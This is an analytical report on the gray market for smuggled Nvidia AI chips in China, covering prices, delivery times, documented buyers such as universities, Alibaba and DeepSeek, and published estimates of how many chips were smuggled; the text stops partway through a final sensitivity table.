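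| Late 2025 | Server with eight B300s | 4 million yuan ($586,000) | $500,000 | About 17% |
| April 2026 | Server with eight B300s | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 86% |
| June 2026 | Server with eight B300s | Over 8 million yuan ($1.17 million) | $550,000 in April | Over 110% |
| December 2026 | Server with eight B300s | $3 million | Not reported | About 445% at April's US price |

**2023 to 2024.** Sellers told the Journal in July 2024 that prices had more than halved since the previous summer, as supply became steadier and panic buying eased. If so, an A100 cost over $45,000 in summer 2023. But two vendors in SEG Plaza quoted Reuters $20,000 in June 2023, and a Hong Kong start-up had offers at about $19,000. Published A100 quotes therefore rose slightly between 2023 and 2024. Prices may have spiked later in summer 2023, or the sellers may have meant the H100, which was then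 very hard to find. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, had told Reuters that premiums could collapse once many Chinese AI start-ups left the market.

Prices fell during the first half of 2025. By early that year, a server with eight H200s cost around $250,000 in China, a modest premium over the global price, according to Arpu's summary of a Journal report. That is about $31,000 per chip, including the server, which is less than the price of an H100 sold on its own in summer 2024. Servers with eight Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had only begun shipping in December, could cost more than $600,000.

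The B200's price kept falling from that level after Washington stopped H20 sales in April, even though the ban sent more buyers to the gray market, so supply must have grown faster than demand. That fits the allegation that Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May alone. Washington's promise in July to allow H20 sales again then reduced demand. DIGITIMES applies the 50% markup to the whole July range of 3 to 3.5 million yuan, but if all of these servers had the same US price, the cheapest sold for about 30% above it.

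Two sets of purchase records show similar prices for older chips. Sharetronic's invoices from May and June 2025 charged about $299,000 per server, though the buyer was its own subsidiary. C4ADS found restricted chips in university and institute contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, at an average price of about $30,000 each. That average is at best a rough guide, because the contracts covered different chip models and bundled the chips with other items.

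**The first half of 2026.** Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that the price of a B300 server had nearly doubled since late 2025. Their four industry sources said that the price rose most sharply after the gray market came under pressure, and that the servers became scarce after the March charges against Supermicro's co-founder.

By June, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own investigations, and Chinese customs officers were blocking H200s that Washington had approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The price of an A100 server had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card, had risen from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in about six months.

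The A100's price rise is the most informative, because few new A100s were presumably entering China by then. If those servers held eight chips each, an A100 cost only about $3,700 in late 2025, a sixth of the 2024 quote. Its price had fallen as an ageing chip's normally does, until buyers who could not get newer models began bidding for chips already in the country.

The calculated markup on the B300 depends heavily on which American price is used. Pan and colleagues' sources put that price at $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives around $400,000 for Nvidia's own DGX version, which makes the markup already about 46% in late 2025 and over 190% in June. Whichever American price is used, the price in yuan for buyers in China roughly doubled between late 2025 and June.

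The largest price rise came in the second half of 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million on 9 November, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a South China Morning Post report, gives $3 million in early December. Downing's "rack" is almost certainly an eight-chip server, since a full cabinet of the previous generation cost $5.6 million in 2025.

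The new American licence rule took effect in mid-November, after the report of a $2.8 million price, so it can't have caused most of the increase unless sellers expected it. Nvidia's own limits on renting to Chinese customers abroad came earlier. Downing describes a requirement that 51% of the business of Nvidia's partners be non-Chinese, which would have pushed some companies from renting overseas to buying hardware in China.

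### The RTX 5090

Several chip sellers told the Financial Times that the price of the RTX 5090 gaming card rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in the five months to December 2026, TechSpot reports. This 150% increase does not measure the markup over the ordinary price, because the ordinary price has also risen.

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, or €2,329 in Germany. By September it cost at least €5,000 there, according to Hintze in *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke*. A price of 50,000 yuan (about $7,300) is roughly 265% above the US launch price. At about $1.15 to the euro, it is less than 30% above the September German price, or around 50% above that price before sales tax. The German comparison is better, although the prices are a few months apart.

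Hintze also relays claims that Chinese AI companies were hoarding the cards despite the ban. If that is why German prices rose, smuggling had raised the ordinary price that gamers in Europe paid too, so the markup understates smuggling's effect on prices.

### Scarcity and demand

B300 prices probably rose in 2026 both because smugglers brought in fewer chips and because more people wanted them. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note on Chinese AI models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba (Qwen). Usage of these models in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level. Serving those users takes a great deal of computing power, so B300 prices might well have risen even without any arrests. Memory had also become more expensive, which raises the cost of servers everywhere.

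Comparing Chinese and American rents helps to separate changes specific to China from worldwide ones. In 2024 a server with A100s was 40% cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. By June 2026 a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. Then, from mid-November, the rent for a B300 rose by nearly 10% in China, while in the United States it had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to 方. A worldwide chip shortage would have pushed up rents in both countries, so the divergence suggests a shortage specific to China, though either stronger Chinese demand or weaker smuggling could have caused it.

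Hardware prices seem to have risen faster than rents. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need 37 months to recover the price, compared with 21 months for one who had paid 4 million. A buyer paying 7 million therefore either expected rents to rise or needed a machine under its own control.

These prices do not measure how many chips were sold. If the price doubles and the number sold falls by half, sellers' revenue stays the same. Very few servers may have sold at the quoted $3 million, because Shenzhen resellers said that B300 servers had been out of stock for some time.

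### Delivery times

**Delivery time** runs from the buyer's commitment, usually an order or a deposit, to the arrival of the goods. It depends first on where the hardware is when the buyer commits. *Stock* is hardware the seller already has, so the buyer can take it at once. With a *preorder*, the buyer reserves chips from a shipment the seller expects. When a seller *sources to order*, they start looking for a supplier only after the buyer commits, and the wait may include a foreign purchase, an inspection and several border crossings.

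| Date | Seller's promise | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Up to dozens of chips at once | Stock |
| July 2024 | Larger quantities in one to two weeks | Preorder |
| August 2024 | Chips in two weeks, from a Shenzhen vendor | Sourced to order |
| Early 2025 | Dozens of servers at once; up to hundreds within a month | Stock and preorder |
| Early 2025 | Blackwell servers within six weeks | Sourced to order |
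| Mid-2025 | B200 servers for immediate collection | Stock |

The first two rows come from the Journal, the third from Swanson and Fu, and those for early 2025 from Arpu. The last row describes the distributors that the Financial Times investigated. Chips delivered within one to two weeks were probably already in China, or on their way, when ordered. Otherwise, the vendor would have to find a seller abroad, pay and arrange transport in that time, which is feasible for a few cards in a suitcase but difficult for a pallet of servers.

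The wait for Blackwell fell from six weeks to nothing within a few months, and its price fell too. At the start of 2025 it was new, and resellers were buying from data-centre operators and authorised customers in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam. By May distributors had servers in stock. Large orders took longer, partly because Nvidia and the server makers had begun inspecting sites more often and more strictly, and authorities in Singapore and Taiwan were paying closer attention.

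Almost all of these delivery times are vendors' promises. James Luo, a Shenzhen vendor with an order for more than a dozen Blackwell servers, expected to ship them by mid-March 2025, but Arpu's summary doesn't record whether he did. His customer paid about $3 million through an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until the seller has met the agreed terms. At $600,000 a server, a dozen would have cost over $7 million, so this was probably a partial payment. Escrow protects a buyer against a vendor who takes the money and disappears, but it doesn't guarantee on-time delivery.

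Hao Global's order for 300 baseboards is a rare case in which quoted delivery times can be checked against actual dates. According to The Wire China's account of the court papers, agents detained the first batch while it was still in the United States, between two and a half and just over six weeks after the deposit. Delivery times quoted by successful sellers exclude cases like this.

Reporters have described shortages in 2026 but have not published waiting times in weeks. In December, buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. People in the trade called the European routes less reliable than the old ones, which presumably makes delivery dates harder to promise.

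Rapid price rises make it risky for the seller as well to agree on a fixed price for later delivery. The RTX 5090's rise from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan averaged about 20% a month. If a vendor had agreed in the autumn to deliver cards in six weeks at that day's price, the market price would have been nearly 30% higher by the delivery date, and the vendor would have had good reason to sell the cards to someone else.

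## Who buys the chips

An **end buyer** is an organisation that buys chips to run them, either for its own work or to rent out. Vendors, distributors and front companies are not end buyers, because they pass the hardware on. A university that rents time on someone else's server is not one either, even if that server contains smuggled chips.

The reported end buyers are universities and research institutes, state and military bodies, start-ups and data-centre operators, and large technology companies. These groups overlap, since several of the universities do military research. Chinese public bodies are among the smallest buyers but the best documented, because they publish much of what they buy and private companies mostly do not.

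### Reading a procurement record

A Chinese public body that wants servers usually publishes a tender describing them, and later a notice naming the winning supplier and the price. A tender shows only that the buyer wanted the chips. An award notice is better evidence, because the buyer must first check that the supplier can fulfil the order, but it doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier for two H200s in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the notice confirmed neither delivery nor the cards' origin.

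Chips that did arrive may be stock from before a ban if they are A100s, A800s or H800s. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and Nvidia could sell them to China until late 2023. An H100 or H200 cannot be pre-ban stock, though an H200 bought in 2026 could in principle be a licensed chip that somebody resold.

### Universities and research institutes

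A 2024 Reuters review of tenders found ten buyers, including the Shandong Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024). Eleven little-known retailers sold them the chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. These sales are weak evidence of smuggling because the retailers may have been selling older stock. Nvidia called the chips "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", the South China Morning Post reported.

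For the New York Times investigation of August 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents. It identified 12 state-affiliated entities that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began, according to its press release (C4ADS, 2024). Some were on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and others were large universities or research laboratories. Most of the documents presumably had nothing to do with AI, and a contract for a server need not name the chips inside, which may explain why such a large search found only 12 buyers.

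The 56 chips that C4ADS found in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 were part of much larger purchases. C4ADS describes such chips as "often hidden" in orders covering many products and suppliers. Bundling makes the chips harder for US officials to find, but it is not evidence that anyone meant to conceal them, because a hospital building an AI system would normally buy storage, networking and servers together.

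The four examples that C4ADS published with its total are less convincing than the total itself:

- Peking University's contract for a medical AI system lists a restricted Nvidia network switch but no Nvidia GPU.
- Minzu University in Beijing bought a facial recognition server, with no chip named.
- Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the contract.
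- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology awarded a contract for four A100s.

Only the last example has both a named restricted GPU and a chosen supplier. C4ADS provides the underlying records only on request, so outsiders cannot readily check the rest.

Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records for the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Six of the purchases totaled 20 chips and cost about 3.3 million yuan, or less than $500,000.

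| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan | Could they be stock from before a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, October | 2 H200s | 874,700 | No |
| Shenzhen University, September | 3 H100s | 769,800 | No |
| Wuhan University of Technology, June | Server with an H100 | 355,000 | No |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | Yes |
| Beihang University, April | 4 A800s | 489,000 | Yes |
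| A public institution in Shenzhen, January | 6 A100s | 484,800 | Yes |

By this test, 14 of the 20 chips could be old stock. The other six, which are H100s and H200s, are much better evidence that the gray market was still supplying universities in 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical's price was about $61,500 per H200, roughly twice the per-chip price of a complete H200 server in early 2025.

Renting gave the same university far more computing power for its money. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. The contracts cost 882,700 yuan in total, almost exactly what the two cards cost in October. Another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. The records contain little information about where the rented servers were. If they were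 in China, the end buyer was the company that owned them, and a search for university purchases would miss that company's purchase.

### State and military-linked bodies

Most of the evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, concerns universities that work with it. Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang, both on the Entity List, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry. At least six blacklisted universities have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the previous few months, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), carried by Scripps News, appears to be the same story. Reuters had published its own findings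 eight days earlier, and the universities it identified probably overlap with CNN's.

A university with military ties does not necessarily buy chips for military work. Northwestern Polytechnical does research related to missiles and military aircraft, but it bought the two H200s for its management school. The PLA Air Force Medical University has a more direct link because it is part of the military. In August 2025 it issued a tender for eight H200s for work on medical AI and biosurveillance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent*. The tender does not show whether the university obtained the chips.

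Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026) summarises another Reuters report, on four universities that bought Supermicro machines. Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Tom's Hardware asks whether these machines came from the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme. That seems unlikely, because the scheme allegedly began around October 2023, when the H100 had already succeeded the A100.

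Broader counts include many lawful purchases. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs* (June 2026) found seven military-linked universities seeking H200s and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips. The records went back to 2011, more than a decade before the controls, and Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations. Many of the requests were for a single eight-chip server.

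The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counted at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia listed as partners and that had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted buyers. One customer was a PLA unit. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

Nvidia says the quantities are too small to matter. A spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Another told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a good argument about training a leading model from scratch, but a weaker one about other military uses. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight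 model, which anyone can download, for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

### Start-ups and data centres

Start-ups do not publish tenders, so most evidence about them comes from interviews. The accounts buyers gave Reuters and The Wall Street Journal are credible but cover few chips.

Data-centre operators buy on a larger scale, judging by the B200 sales the Financial Times investigated and Sharetronic's invoices. Neither set of documents shows where the machines ended up.

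Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* (2025). This planned total, the largest figure for data centres, averages about 3,200 chips per site and is nearly five times the 24,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates from the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times.

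Quartz does not report that anyone found the chips installed, and it notes that the companies would have needed licences Washington had not granted. A company seeking land, electricity or investors has reason to announce an ambitious site before it has a supplier. The plans show strong demand for restricted chips and some confidence that buyers could get them, but planned purchases do not belong in a count of smuggled goods.

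### Alibaba

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company based in Hangzhou in eastern China, is the largest company that press reports have named as a recipient. Hawkins and Lindberg reported for Bloomberg in May 2026 (*US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*) that some of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers sold to OBON, the Bangkok company, allegedly went to Alibaba. Their sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, described Alibaba as one of several end customers. US authorities had not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing.

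Some retellings go further than the original. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's AI Chips Reached China's Alibaba Through Thailand* implies that all $2.5 billion worth of equipment ended up at Alibaba. Hawkins and Lindberg report that import records show OBON's purchases rising steeply in April and May 2025, but the records do not show who received the servers next.

Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and no involvement in the alleged smuggling. Its spokesperson did not directly answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had ever used banned Nvidia chips in China. In a fuller statement quoted by Mujtaba, Alibaba said it had never used any such chips "at our data centers". This denial clearly covers Alibaba's own sites, but not obviously those of other companies.

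The evidence that Alibaba rented chips abroad is much stronger. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story, describes 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed. One entry records a $2.12 billion refundable deposit from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, for 615 systems. Another records $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems.

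Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full cabinets rather than eight-chip servers. If each cabinet held 72 chips, the two entries covered about 76,000. But Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that the records include amendments and overlapping deals, and that Reuters could not establish which ones Megaspeed fulfilled. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

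A New York Times investigation, summarised in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), connects this rental business to smuggling. Five people told the newspaper that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Two of them said smugglers sometimes took chips meant for such data centres into China, but this does not show that Alibaba received them. The Times also reported that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a Hangzhou institute with military ties, but it was unclear whether the lab received any of Megaspeed's chips.

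On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Apex and Megaspeed on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That wording does not require a finding that either company had already diverted chips. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

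If Alibaba could rent tens of thousands of Blackwell chips abroad, it had less reason than most Chinese companies to buy smuggled ones. It may still have wanted some chips in China, for example to process data that customers would not send overseas.

### DeepSeek

The reports about DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer, concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. That older stock cannot include the chips in the reports, because Blackwell did not yet exist.

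In December 2025 The Information cited six people who said that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises the alleged method:

1. Sellers shipped the servers lawfully to data centres in Southeast Asia.
2. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them there.
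3. Dealers then took the servers apart and moved the hardware through customs under false pretences.
4. Workers reassembled the systems in China.

This would explain how smuggled servers could pass an inspection abroad. Nvidia responded that "smuggling seems far-fetched" but that it pursues any tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. Three months later, American prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had deceived inspectors about servers already in China. These separate allegations make The Information's account more plausible.

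A senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to a Reuters story in Arab News. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

Technical evidence followed in November. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models* reports that researchers used a "fingerprinting" method to identify the GPUs used to train openly released models, and concluded that developers had trained DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese models on Blackwells. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports the same finding. The method does not depend on informants, but it presumably cannot distinguish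 a Blackwell rented in Malaysia from one smuggled to Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek therefore probably used Blackwells. The claim that the chips were in China is less certain, because it depends on The Information's unnamed sources and an official who did not explain the evidence.

### Small purchases and large shipments

The 56 chips that C4ADS found in half a year of contracts were worth $1.7 million. Prosecutors say servers worth 300 times as much reached China through the Supermicro scheme in two months. Even Hao Global, the small Texas company, sent more than 30 times as many chips to China as C4ADS found.

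Incomplete university records are unlikely to account for most of this difference. Three hundred servers can cost over $100 million and need a building with enough power and cooling, while the documented university purchases range from one chip to eight. Data-centre operators, cloud companies and leading AI developers are much more likely to place orders as large as 300 servers, and they have no general duty to publish what they buy. The appliance company that ordered 2,400 H100s through William is an exception, unless it was buying for somebody else. In most of the large cases, the published evidence traces the chips to a distributor, a warehouse or a border crossing, but not to an end buyer.

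## How large the market is

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips in China. Published totals are extrapolated from court cases, press reports and online listings, and the high end of the most thorough estimate is more than five times the low end. News articles add to the confusion by comparing figures that measure different things.

### Four quantities

The number of chips advertised is the number sellers say they can supply. CNAS found about 100,000 H100s advertised in Chinese listings in December 2024, though it thinks some of the listings were probably fake.

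The number *allegedly diverted* is the number of chips that prosecutors, investigators or reporters believe left the lawful supply chain and went to China. Epoch AI lists cases that add up to about 157,000 chips. Almost a third of these are 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported. Nobody has located them, and they may never have left Southeast Asia.

The relevant figure for smuggling is the number of chips that arrived in the mainland, which is also the hardest to establish. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s are unusual because a plea deal supports the claim that they reached the mainland.

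*Computing capacity* is the number of chips weighted by their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures it in H100-equivalents, so 1,000 A100s count as about 315 and 1,000 B200s as about 2,500. A smuggler who switches from A100s to B200s delivers about eight times the capacity with the same number of chips.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which matters a great deal for the H20. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully bought almost 1.5 million H20s. Because the H20 is slow, these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

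### The estimates from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip rules, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald judged in CNAS (2023) that smugglers were bringing in hundreds to low thousands of chips that year. They also modelled a concerted smuggling effort and gave a 50% chance that it would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. At the top of their range, smugglers would take about 4% of the world's AI chip production in 2025. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, likewise described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent".

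Grunewald and Fist revised their forecast in June 2025, after the newspaper investigations of 2024. Their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, eleven times the earlier figure. CNAS gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

These numbers, like the later ones, come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. ChinaTalk gives the 90% interval for CNAS's 2024 estimate as roughly 17,500 to 780,000 chips.

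CNAS modelled two routes. In one, front companies buy small batches from resellers and pass them to vendors in China. In the other, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders thousands of servers, keeps some for real customers and sends the rest to China. CNAS assumed between one and ten such cloud companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Middle values for these ranges give about 63,000 chips a year by this route alone.

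CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the small-batch route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that the cloud route did too, and a 5% chance that its framework was wrong. The 20% looks too low for 2025. The two largest sets of allegations since then, about OBON and Megaspeed, concern Southeast Asian companies buying on a very large scale. Unlocated GPUs make up 37% of Megaspeed's imports, close to the bottom of the range CNAS assumed.

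ChinaTalk extended the count to 2025 and reached a total of about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, but it must be from 2026 because it uses the charges against Supermicro employees. Those charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk calculated its total by adding 312,000 chips for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 for 2024, counting each of the 2024 chips as a full H100. Epoch AI reads CNAS as assuming that about a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, so the 2024 figure is somewhat too high. ChinaTalk got its 90% interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the lower ends of the two years' ranges and then the upper ends. This method is correct only if the errors in the two years' estimates are always the same size and in the same direction. Otherwise, the interval should be narrower.

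Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2024, if smugglers made a concerted effort | 12,500 chips | Very wide |
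| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,500–780,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips for 2024, not much above CNAS's, and 280,000 for 2025, an increase of two-thirds. Estimated computing capacity grew faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were B200s and B300s. The difference between 140,000 and 660,000 in the table is therefore not one year's growth.

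Reported prices allow a rough estimate of the market's value in dollars. In 2024, sellers charged from $32,400 for a loose H100 to about $50,000 for one in a finished server, so 169,000 chips would have sold for $5.5 to $8.5 billion. The Financial Times reported a billion dollars of sales in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates covered about 24,000 chips, or $42,000 each. At that price, 280,000 chips would have cost almost $12 billion. The total for the two years is roughly $17 to $20 billion, about what China spent on lawful H20s. The uncertainty about the number of chips carries over to these sums.

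### The resale method, worked by hand

Every smuggled chip leaves the lawful supply chain abroad and then reaches a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from sales inside China (resale) and once from cases of chips leaving lawful channels (diversion). If both methods were perfect, they would give the same total.

The resale method multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. A simplified version for 2024 needs only a calculator:

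1. Epoch AI uses CNAS's range of 38 to 150 vendors. CNAS had started from the 70 or so sellers in The Wall Street Journal's investigation, which matched its own search, and allowed for about half or double that number. The midpoint is about 75.
2. Each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month. The midpoint is about 1,560.
3. Multiplying the two, before rounding, gives about 118,000 chips.
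4. Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports without using the market. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, so the total is 118,000 divided by 0.82, or about 144,000.

This is a reconstruction, not Epoch AI's own calculation, which runs a simulation over the full ranges.

Each midpoint here is geometric, meaning the square root of the product of the range's two ends. An ordinary average would put the typical vendor at 6,102 chips a year, which makes little sense given that the Journal's sellers spoke of dozens a month. Epoch AI treats the number of vendors as lognormal, so the median of 75 is about twice the low estimate of 38 and half the high estimate of 150. Sales per vendor are similarly lopsided, with many small sellers and a few very large ones. With ordinary averages for both inputs, step 3 would give 574,000 chips, almost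 five times as many.

One difference from the hand calculation probably raises the median in Epoch AI's simulation. CNAS drew a single average sales figure and applied it to every vendor, while Epoch AI lets sales vary by vendor and also includes good and bad years that affect all vendors. Vendors with very high and very low sales then partly offset each other, so fewer runs produce extreme totals and the median moves closer to the mean, which is higher.

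Reporters published fewer counts of vendors for 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also split the year into periods before, during and after the H20 ban. For the ban period, it assumed the very largest vendors could sell at a rate of 40,000 chips a year, to account for companies like Gate of the Era.

The weakest input is the number of chips per vendor. CNAS calculated an average of about 200 a year from news reports, which is almost exactly the bottom of the range it used in the model. It reasonably chose a much higher top because several single orders had been for thousands of chips and reporters may have missed larger operations. But the hand calculation gives only about 18,000 chips for 2024 if the average vendor sold 200, and about 40,000 if each sold three dozen a month, as some of the Journal's sellers might have. Most of the estimated market consists of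 sales by large vendors that reporters have mostly not seen.

### The diversion method

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that Supermicro employees diverted, according to the indictment, account for 141,000 of these, and Megaspeed's unlocated GPUs account for another 111,000. Two entries totaling 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million, appear to come from the fraud case in Singapore. Everything else, including Hao Global, William, Mike and the student with the suitcase, adds only about 14,000.

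The total leaves out schemes that have not been discovered, and it may include chips that never reached China or sales that were falsely alleged.

Epoch AI discounts the two big cases individually. It puts the value of the diverted Supermicro servers between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion, because the indictment alleges that "most" of the servers went to China. For Megaspeed, its range is zero to 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80%.

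For the second, Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of diverted capacity that has come to light. Its median estimate of this rate is about 25%. It had no direct evidence for this number, so it relied on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling on this scale resembles financial crime more than drug trafficking, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

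The published account gives the range of detection rates as 10% to 80% (median 25%) in the main text, but as 10% to 60% (median 24.5%) in a note. The model probably used the range in the note, because the geometric mean of 10% and 60% is 24.5%, while that of 10% and 80% is about 28%.

Anyone who divides 282,000 by 24.5% gets about 1.15 million, more than double Epoch AI's published median of 530,000 for this method. The discounts explain most of the gap. Here ordinary midpoints are the sensible choice, because Megaspeed's range starts at zero:

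1. Three-quarters of the Supermicro total is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Half of the Megaspeed total is about 55,000.
3. The smaller cases add 30,000, for a sum of about 191,000.
4. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves about 153,000.
5. Dividing by 24.5% gives about 620,000.

That is still 17% above 530,000. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the shapes of the distributions, or from further discounts on the smaller cases.

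### Combining the two

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure.

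The median rises because of how Epoch AI combines the two sets of simulation results. It takes a random result from each set, averages the two with the chosen weights, and repeats. Both sets include a few very large totals, and averaging spreads their influence over more of the combined results.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the lower end of either method. Averaging would reduce the error in this way if the two methods made independent mistakes, but they share some of their evidence. Five cases, including William's and Mike's, appear on both lists, and the same few journalists supplied much of the rest.

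A more cautious approach is to suppose that either method might be right and pool their results instead of averaging them. If both estimates are roughly lognormal, the 90% interval would then be about 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median would hardly change, but 290,000 would be a less secure minimum than the published interval suggests.

### How far the answer moves

The table shows the two hand-worked estimates recalculated with one input changed at a time. The resale rows give the number of chips in 2024, and the diversion rows give H100-equivalents through 2025.

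| Method | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | As above | 144,000 |
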